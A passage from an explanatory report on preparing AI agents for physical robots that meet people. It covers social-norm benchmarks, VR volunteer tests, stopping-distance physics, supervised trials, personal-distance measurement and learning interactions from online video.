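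These scores are for 2025 models, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. The questions are also a limited test of manners because all the annotators were American and the models received no sound. In an earlier version of the paper, Rezaei and colleagues also tried 11 questions about videos from a robot's viewpoint. People got only eight fully right, and 11 questions are too few to compare models.

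The test did expose a weakness that matters for any agent that learns by watching. Models tended to choose an action they had just seen someone perform, even when it was the wrong action for them to take. *EgoGapBench* (2026) describes a trial that added one extra option to 543 of these questions, an action that somebody in the video was performing. Models chose it often enough to lower their accuracy sharply, but adding a random action didn't have this effect.

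Recognising a norm is also much easier than acting on it. In *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o, a 2024 model, correctly answered 92.5% of picture-based questions about five norms. *NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead gave models an ordinary goal in a simulated scene without telling them which norm applied. The 550 scenes involved norms such as waiting in a queue, not interrupting, and walking up to someone before talking to them. Three newer models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro) reached the goal in 67.4% of trials on average but followed the norm in only 24.7%.

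The models did better when the instructions named a broad category of norm, and better still when they stated the rule. Much of the difficulty was therefore in noticing that a norm applied. With Gemini 3 Pro, a description of the relevant people and objects helped more than a list of general norms. So even if a developer gives the agent a carefully confirmed list of a community's norms, the agent still needs to recognise the situations in which each one applies.

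The most recent scores come from the hidden-norm test by Li and colleagues, from November 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.3%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 44.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 24.0%. The human figure is 88.0%, but an average newcomer would presumably do worse, because the researchers reported the best performance on each norm. Fifty participants each tried two of the 25 norms, which gave about four attempts per norm.

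Li and colleagues also ran a version in which the model could read the norm from the start, and developers can do the same with their agents. If an agent breaks a rule it has just been told in plain words, better observation won't help, and the agent shouldn't go on to meet people. If it obeys stated rules but misses unstated ones, the developer can tell it the important rules directly and keep working on the rest.

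### Volunteers in headsets

Volunteers can tell the developer how the agent makes them feel, and if they meet it through a VR headset, it can't injure them by bumping into them. The developer can also load a virtual copy of the robot the agent will be moved into. In *VRGym*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2019) connected a virtual world to ROS, a widely used set of robot software, and had ten people meet a virtual Baxter robot that waved back and shook hands. They give no ratings or success rates, so their work shows that such a test is possible but not whether people liked the robot.

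It's better to ask raters separately whether the agent made people uncomfortable, whether it broke a rule, and whether it seemed human. The VR raters who judged Kou and colleagues' walking agent used a scale whose top mark meant both "socially considerate" and "highly rational", so an agent that made everyone comfortable by taking a long detour could lose marks.

An average rating can hide the people who matter most. If 24 of 30 volunteers rate an agent 5 and the other six rate it 1, the average is 4.2. The developer should find out what those six have in common, and should recruit people who dislike being crowded, since logs tend to under-represent them. Volunteers also need to be free to walk away during the test, and the developer should record it as a result if the agent follows them.

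Even a well-run VR test has gaps, because volunteers know that the robot weighs nothing, that they agreed to meet it, and that they can take off the headset. The work should stop if anyone reports being followed, cornered or touched against their will, or if one group of people is consistently less comfortable than the others. A high rating for likeness shouldn't offset either result.

### What a physical body changes

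A virtual character can stop between one frame and the next, but a robot has momentum. If it travels at speed v, takes a time t to react and then slows at a rate a, it needs this much room to stop:

stopping distance = v × t + v² / 2a

Suppose a robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, then slows by one metre per second every second. At a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second, it needs 1.4 metres to stop. If it starts to react when a person is 1.2 metres away, it will hit them at about 0.6 metres per second. A distance limit that worked in a virtual world would fail here, so the robot has to slow down well before it reaches the limit. At half the speed, it needs 46 centimetres to stop and has a quarter of the kinetic energy.

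A robot also makes noise. A virtual character is silent unless somebody adds sound, as Kou and colleagues did with footsteps that grew louder as the agent approached. The sound of a robot's motors might alert people that it is coming, or startle a sleeping patient. Francis and colleagues list unacceptable speed, jittery movement and unexpected head turns among the things that make people less comfortable. Worn wheels or a loose joint could add jitter that the virtual copy never had.

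A robot can't teleport, so it has to travel the whole way to the person it needs to reach. On the way it passes people who have nothing to do with its task, and it may block a corridor while it waits for them. A developer who removed teleports from the training data still has to test these journeys, because the log may contain few complete ones.

Unlike people who choose to enter a virtual world, hospital visitors don't choose to meet a robot. The robot therefore needs a stop button that people can reach and a spoken command that works for strangers.

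The right behaviour also depends on the robot's job. Francis and colleagues point out that when a robot is taking an emergency drug to a doctor, politeness matters less than arriving. They suggest that a delivery robot should arguably keep farther from people than a guide robot. An agent trained on people chatting in a virtual room has no examples of these jobs in its training data.

### Supervised trials

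Physical trials should start in an empty room, then include informed volunteers, and only later move to a public building. Francis and colleagues recommend a safety layer, which is separate software that blocks dangerous actions, and a human monitor. Without a safety layer, they say, a monitor must be ready to stop the robot or the test should stay in simulation. A developer putting a newly trained agent into a heavy machine would be wise to have both a safety layer and a monitor.

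The developer's colleagues are poor test subjects. Researchers told Francis and colleagues about several robots that had a good record of avoiding the team that built them but then ran into visitors, probably because team members had unconsciously learned to keep out of the way. People who work with robots also forgive more of their mistakes. Trials should therefore include people who have never met the robot, and run long enough to show how their behaviour changes once they are used to it.

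A robot can have no collisions because people keep moving out of its way. To check for this, the developer can record how people walk through a corridor when the robot is absent, when it is parked and when it is moving. If people take longer routes or wait in doorways when the robot is there, it is inconveniencing them, even if nobody complains.

A trial like this can measure comfort, compliance and physical safety together, in the place where the robot will work. It can't measure much about rare events. One deployment at Google covered more than 3,000 kilometres, but most projects will cover far less, and 300 encounters without a problem leave the same uncertainty in a corridor as in a simulator. The developer should halt the trial after any unplanned contact until they have found the cause. They should also halt it if the monitor has to step in to protect someone, or if people repeatedly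 back away and the robot keeps approaching.

### How close a robot may come

Logs record how close people let other people come, but people may want a different distance from a machine. The adults in Boston, for example, chose how close a human stranger or a human-looking avatar could come. Skorupski and colleagues cite earlier research in which people moved closer to less realistic avatars than to more realistic ones, so people might let a crude virtual model of a robot come closer than they would let the robot itself.

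Neither Kou and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues measured how close people would let a physical robot come. A developer can measure this by repeating the Boston procedure with the robot in place of the stranger and a virtual copy of the robot in the headset.

Twenty people would probably be enough to compare the two settings. If preferences vary as much as they did in Boston (a standard deviation of about 25 centimetres, with a correlation of 0.73 between the settings), the difference between each person's two distances would have a standard deviation of about 18 centimetres. The average difference would be accurate to within about 9 centimetres. The developer could use this average to correct distances from later VR tests, at least for the same robot moving at the same speed. Individuals would still differ, so the robot should start from a cautious distance and let people come closer.

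### Learning from video instead

A developer could avoid some of these problems by learning from video of people in physical places. People in such videos have weight, can't teleport, and both feel it when they touch. For *HumiMimic*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,200 clips of two people interacting, from YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and other sites. They used software to estimate both people's movements in three dimensions and then replace one person with a humanoid robot, adjusting the robot's pose to keep its balance and its position relative to the partner. They did this for two robots, the Unitree R1 Edu and the HighTorque Mini-hi.

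The video clips total about 4.6 hours. The classroom recordings that Wang and colleagues used to predict speaking turns are six times as long in total and show groups of three or four, where a newcomer has to find a place and wait for a turn. The clips show only pairs and last from about 3 to 33 seconds, so they probably leave out much of how people approach each other and part. About 21% show social exchanges, 17% show sports, and 13% show sparring, which a developer would have to exclude to train a polite robot.

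People also upload what they think is worth watching, so an ordinary conversation in which everyone keeps a sensible distance is less likely to end up on TikTok than a dance or a prank. Virtual-world logs record ordinary interactions too, along with formal sanctions such as mutes and blocks. The consent problem is no easier with video, since the people in the clips probably never expected the footage to be used to train a robot.

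Logs also give more accurate positions than video. A standard program for estimating bodies from video left them sunk about 36 centimetres into the floor on average, and Le and colleagues reduced this to less than one centimetre. After the transfer, the robots' joints were still 6 to 8 centimetres from their targets on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a wave, but in a hug, an arm as stiff as the one in the head-patting example would press about 60 newtons harder if it ended up 6 centimetres too far in.

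Video is still much better than three-point tracking for recording feet, posture and touch, which the tracking can only estimate or can't detect. But video doesn't measure force, and Le and colleagues scored contact with a threshold of 20 centimetres, which is too coarse to tell a pat from a hand hovering over someone's head. The robot's build also limits what it can copy. In simulation, the Mini-hi couldn't hug anyone because its shoulders are too broad and its arms too short.

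The researchers also trained five existing programs to generate a robot's response to a partner's movements. When the partner kicked a ball, the robot was supposed to move to receive it. One program, Duolando, responded fairly naturally, but another, InterGen, sometimes copied the kick instead.

The Unitree robot then hugged and shook hands with a person in physical trials, and Le and colleagues report that it caused no harm. But it was following preset movements and didn't adjust them to the person, so it would have carried on with the hug even if the person had changed their mind and pulled away.
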